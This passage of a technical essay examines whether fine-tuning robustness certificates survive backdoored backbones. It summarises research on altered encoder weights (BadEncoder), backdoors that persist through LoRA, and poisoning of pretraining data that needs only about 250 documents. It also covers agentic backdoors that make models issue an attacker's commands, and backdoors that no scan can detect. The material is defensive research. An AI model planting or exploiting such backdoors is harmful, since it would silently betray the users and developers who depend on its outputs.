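| Ant with the yellow square | +1 | 0.09 to 0.1 | "bee" |

Every head that training on poisoned data could produce gives the attacker's answer, "bee", for the second photograph, so AGT certifies that answer as stable. AGT could not certify it as correct, but the engineer would notice this only by testing a labelled photograph that contains the square. Certified accuracy on ordinary test photographs is 100%.

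Tighter bounds would not help, because even with no flipped labels, when w is exactly 0.1, the model classifies the ant with the square as a bee. FCert, the few-shot method based on trimmed distances, would give this wrong answer its largest possible certificate, because the photograph's feature is identical to a real bee's. Partition voting would do the same if all the heads used this backbone and learned the task correctly.

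### Encoders with altered weights

Real backbones can behave much like this one. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) altered the weights of clean image backbones pretrained with SimCLR so that images with a trigger got feature vectors close to those of a class the attacker had chosen. Other images kept nearly the same vectors. They then trained heads with two hidden layers on clean data for other tasks, such as recognizing traffic signs.

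The heads assigned between 95.0% and 99.7% of triggered test images to the attacker's class. With clean backbones the figure was at most 12%, except on house numbers, where the chosen class happened to be the most common one. Accuracy on ordinary images mostly changed by less than one percentage point, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. The attack also worked on OpenAI's CLIP and on a Google backbone pretrained on ImageNet.

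For the attack to succeed, the head has to correctly classify at least one of the reference images the attacker picks from the target class, and the attacker can't control whether it does. With two other reference images, each used alone, the success rate fell to 12% and 0.2%.

*BadEncoder* is an early example. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a review, describes later attacks on graph and multimodal backbones. It stresses that these backdoors change the feature space and not only the decision boundary.

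Adapters tend to leave such backdoors in place. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, planted backdoors in language models and then fine-tuned them on clean film-review sentences. The table shows the percentage of triggered sentences for which LLaMA still gave the attacker's answer. In one setting, the attacker knew only the task and planted the backdoor using a similar dataset; in the other, the attacker had the victim's training data.

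| Trigger | Task known: all weights trained | Task known: LoRA | Data known: all weights trained | Data known: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 34 | 100 | 36 | 100 |
| Fixed sentence | 14 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Sentence structure | 47 | 71 | 92 | 99 |

Fine-tuning all the weights often weakened the backdoor, but it had almost no effect when the trigger was a fixed sentence and the attacker had the data. Users therefore can't rely on full fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

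These results show a drawback of training few weights. Liang and colleagues found that LoRA resisted backdoors in the fine-tuning data better than full fine-tuning did. But when the backdoor is already in the backbone, the same limited capacity to change the model helps preserve it.

### Poisoned pretraining data

An attacker who can't alter a backbone's weights may still be able to alter its training data. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained CLIP-style models on 3 million captioned images from the web. When 300 of those images (0.01%) were poisoned, adding a small patch to an image made the model give the attacker's answer about half the time. Making the model misclassify one particular image took even fewer, with three poisoned images succeeding in 40% of attempts.

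The features changed much as in the toy case. The average similarity between two random images rose from about 0.1 to 0.78 when both had the patch, on a scale where 1 means that their feature vectors point the same way.

Those success rates are for classifying images by their distance to class names. Carlini and Terzis also trained linear heads on the features. Errors planted for a single image carried over to these heads, but the patch backdoor sometimes affected only the class-name classifier. The evidence that poisoned pretraining data can compromise a trained head is therefore weaker than the evidence that altered weights can.

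Adding clean data does not reliably dilute the attack. Carlini and Terzis found that 300 poisoned images had roughly the same effect whether the training set had 50,000 images or 3 million. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Their backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant it and 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

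When Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share, even as the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. This is encouraging for the fine-tuning stage because some certificates tolerate a roughly fixed share of poisoned examples. A larger dataset therefore raises the number they cover without making the attacker any stronger.

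Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then trained the models on only clean data to operate a computer. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of triggered prompts. The smallest, with 0.6 billion, did so on 13.1%. A different kind of trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model.

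With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiments, the success rate was 1.4% in a single run. A simple backdoor may take few documents to plant, but a more complex one that has to survive later training seems to take many more.

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that the loss of overall quality grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share of the pretraining data. A backdoor that needs only a tiny share may therefore have no visible effect on ordinary benchmarks.

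It is less clear how easily attackers can get text into a pretraining dataset. Earlier work focused on sources such as Wikipedia, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in one modern dataset. The paper identifies a broader route through content that outsiders add to other people's web pages.

### Which gaps a wider certificate could close

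A certificate against malicious backbone weights would have to hold for every possible backbone as well as every permitted dataset. Without some restriction on the backbone, this is impossible for any head that can give more than one answer, because an arbitrary backbone can map any photograph to a feature vector that changes the head's answer. A proof could cover backbones whose feature vectors all stay within a small distance of a trusted backbone's by treating each feature as an interval. It would not cover the *BadEncoder* attack, which moves the feature vectors of triggered images a long way.

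The usual definition of a poisoning attack already covers poisoned pretraining data, and in principle AGT could start from the first step of pretraining, but its intervals would grow too wide to be useful. In the one-weight model from earlier, the interval's width is (n/b)((1 + α)ᵀ − 1). With one bad example in each batch of 1,000, a learning rate of 0.001 and 100,000 steps, the width exceeds 10⁴⁰, while the true spread is at most 0.001.

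Partition voting avoids this growth but needs many backbones, each pretrained on a separate part of the data. Tolerating 250 added documents takes at least 500 backbones. The largest model in the gibberish experiments was trained on 260 billion tokens, and splitting those among 500 backbones would leave 520 million for each.

An attacker who can poison both datasets can cause errors that poisoning either one alone could not. Suppose the toy backbone has a second feature, which is 200 when the yellow square is present and 0 otherwise. This time the square leaves z unchanged. The head's weight for the new feature starts at zero and stays there during clean training, so the square has no effect.

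Now the attacker replaces one of the 100 training photographs with a photograph of an ant with the square, labeled "bee". Even with each gradient clipped at 1, the new weight moves to 0.001. That adds 0.2 to the score of any ant with the square, which outweighs the −0.098 from the first feature and changes the answer to "bee".

AGT would still correctly certify ordinary photographs, because their second feature is zero. It would not certify a photograph of an ant with the square, but the engineer has none to test. A certificate that also allowed for changes to the test image could expose the problem if the square fell within the permitted changes.

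If the backbone was pretrained on some of the fine-tuning examples, altering one of them could change the backbone as well as the head. Even a changed label could do this in CLIP-style training, where a caption works much like a label. A certificate that covers this case would have to account for the altered example's effect on both pretraining and fine-tuning, so removing the overlap is usually easier. Duplicate detection may miss some of the overlap, since Carlini and Terzis argue that attackers can get past such filters with small changes.

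A backbone can be so sensitive that tiny changes to an image move its features a long way, even if nobody has tampered with anything. A certificate can already account for this by letting the inputs vary, but it then certifies less, as it did for the retinal scans.

### Scans and undetectable backdoors

A scan that finds no signs of a backdoor in a finished model does not prove that the model is clean. Jia and colleagues tried two detectors, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, and neither could identify the classifiers built on backbones the researchers had altered. A version of MNTD adapted to examine the backbones directly also had low accuracy.

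Zhao and colleagues instead looked for triggered inputs. They trained a second model on randomly assigned labels, using a small set of extra weights. This training lowered the model's confidence on ordinary sentences but not on triggered ones, because it left the backdoor intact. Rejecting inputs that received high-confidence predictions stopped every rare-word and fixed-sentence attack on LLaMA with LoRA when the attacker knew only the task. Attacks based on sentence structure still succeeded 29% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by one or two points.

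In theory, some backdoors can escape every practical scan. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for two settings with different assumptions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

An attacker can use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any classifier when the inspector can only query the model. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model behaves differently from the original only when the input contains a valid signature. If forging signatures is infeasible, so is finding even one input on which the two models' outputs differ.

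The other result holds even when the inspector can see everything, including the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It applies to certain models built on random features, such as random Fourier features and a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but chooses numbers that only look random. No efficient test can tell the resulting model from an honest one if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For the ReLU network, the assumption is instead that it is hard to find a hidden sparse pattern in noisy data.

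These simple models resemble a frozen backbone with a trained head because their random features stay fixed. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove the result for deep networks such as ResNet-18 or for language models, and it doesn't apply to an inspector with unlimited computing power.

The result limits certificates as well as scans. In a backdoored model of this kind, a slight change to any input can flip the answer, so a sound certifier can never certify an input against changes of that size. If an efficient certifier often succeeded on the honestly trained version, its success rate would distinguish the two models, which the result rules out. A sound, efficient certifier must therefore almost always fail on the honestly trained version too.

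Backdoors from poisoned data may be easier to study. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose trigger rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can learn the rule from 250 labelled examples, a defender with 250 such examples can learn it by repeating the training, so an attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

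Kaneko's proof assumes that the defender can inspect the model and already has representative examples with and without the trigger. Getting those examples may be the hardest part. The proof is about working out the trigger rule, which is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists. It does not cover altered weights or rigged random numbers.

### Knowing where the backbone came from

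A cryptographic checksum from the publisher can show that a downloaded backbone matches the released file. This rules out a third party who alters a public backbone and uploads it again, one of the attackers *BadEncoder* considers. It does not rule out a dishonest publisher or poisoned pretraining data.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stronger check, in which the trainer proves mathematically that it followed an agreed procedure. The client, or a protocol shared among several parties, would have to supply the random numbers, because a backdoor could be hidden in them. Producing the proof would take the trainer considerably more work than the training itself. A model trained faithfully on poisoned data would still pass the check.

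Dealing with poisoned data requires controlling what goes into pretraining. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the origin of the pretraining text as part of a model's security. They also warn that filters would need to catch nearly all the poison, and that poisoned documents are hard to detect when they look ordinary. Trusted sources lower the risk, but nobody can currently prove by how much.

### Bounds through the frozen layers

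Bounding the features of a changed test image gives a guarantee about the finished model, no matter who made the backbone. If no pixel change up to ε can alter the answer, no trigger within that limit works on that image, whether someone planted it or it arose by accident. If the yellow square fell within the limit, the toy backbone's feature interval for an ant would include both −1 and +1, and the proof would correctly fail.

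Most demonstrated triggers are much larger than the changes these proofs cover. The standard trigger in *BadEncoder* was a white square covering about a tenth of the image. *BadEncoder* also tested PatchGuard, which provides guarantees against altered patches, and found those guarantees insufficient against its attack.

Sosnin and colleagues note that interval and CROWN bounds also tend to weaken exponentially as networks get deeper. Averaging over random noise avoids this problem but requires a limit on the size of the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows how much noise the defender will add can plan a larger trigger.

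### Votes from separate backbones

A vote among several backbones can protect against malicious weights if only a few of the backbones are compromised. The vote-gap rule from partition voting still applies, but the backbones must be separate. The 500 adapters that Ghitu and Wicker trained all shared one backbone, so a single compromised file could have affected every vote.

Suppose nine backbones each have a head trained on a separate ninth of the fine-tuning data, and eight of them vote "ant". The lead is seven votes, so the answer is safe against three bad votes. The bad votes could come from any mixture of compromised backbones and added or removed training examples.

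With little data, it may be better to train every head on all of it and compute an AGT certificate for each. If seven of the eight "ant" votes are certified as stable, the worst case under poisoned fine-tuning data is seven votes to two. With that five-vote lead, "ant" still wins if two backbones are also compromised.

Both calculations use an assumed number of bad backbones, which cannot be checked from the votes. Backbones from nine companies may have been trained on the same web pages. Since 250 documents were enough at every model size in the gibberish experiments, the same documents could compromise all nine. To be independent, the backbones would need separate pretraining data as well as separate makers. Using nine backbones also takes about nine times as much computing for each prediction.

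### When the backbone is trusted and the task data are not

Defenders of fine-tuning certificates can reply that a partial guarantee is useful when it covers the data most likely to be poisoned. The hospital in the retinal-scan experiment, for example, trusted its original scans but not the new ones. In such a case, it is reasonable to model the risk by treating the backbone as fixed.

A backbone is one file that many users can examine once, whereas new task data may keep arriving from unfamiliar sources. But a compromised backbone can affect everyone who builds on it. Jia and colleagues showed that one altered backbone could carry backdoors for several tasks at once.

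The reply is weaker for someone who downloads a backbone trained on unfiltered web data, but the certificate still helps to trace errors. If a prediction certified as stable turns out to be wrong, poisoning of the fine-tuning data within the budget cannot have changed it. The user can then look for a fault in the backbone, an attack larger than the budget, or an ordinary mistake.
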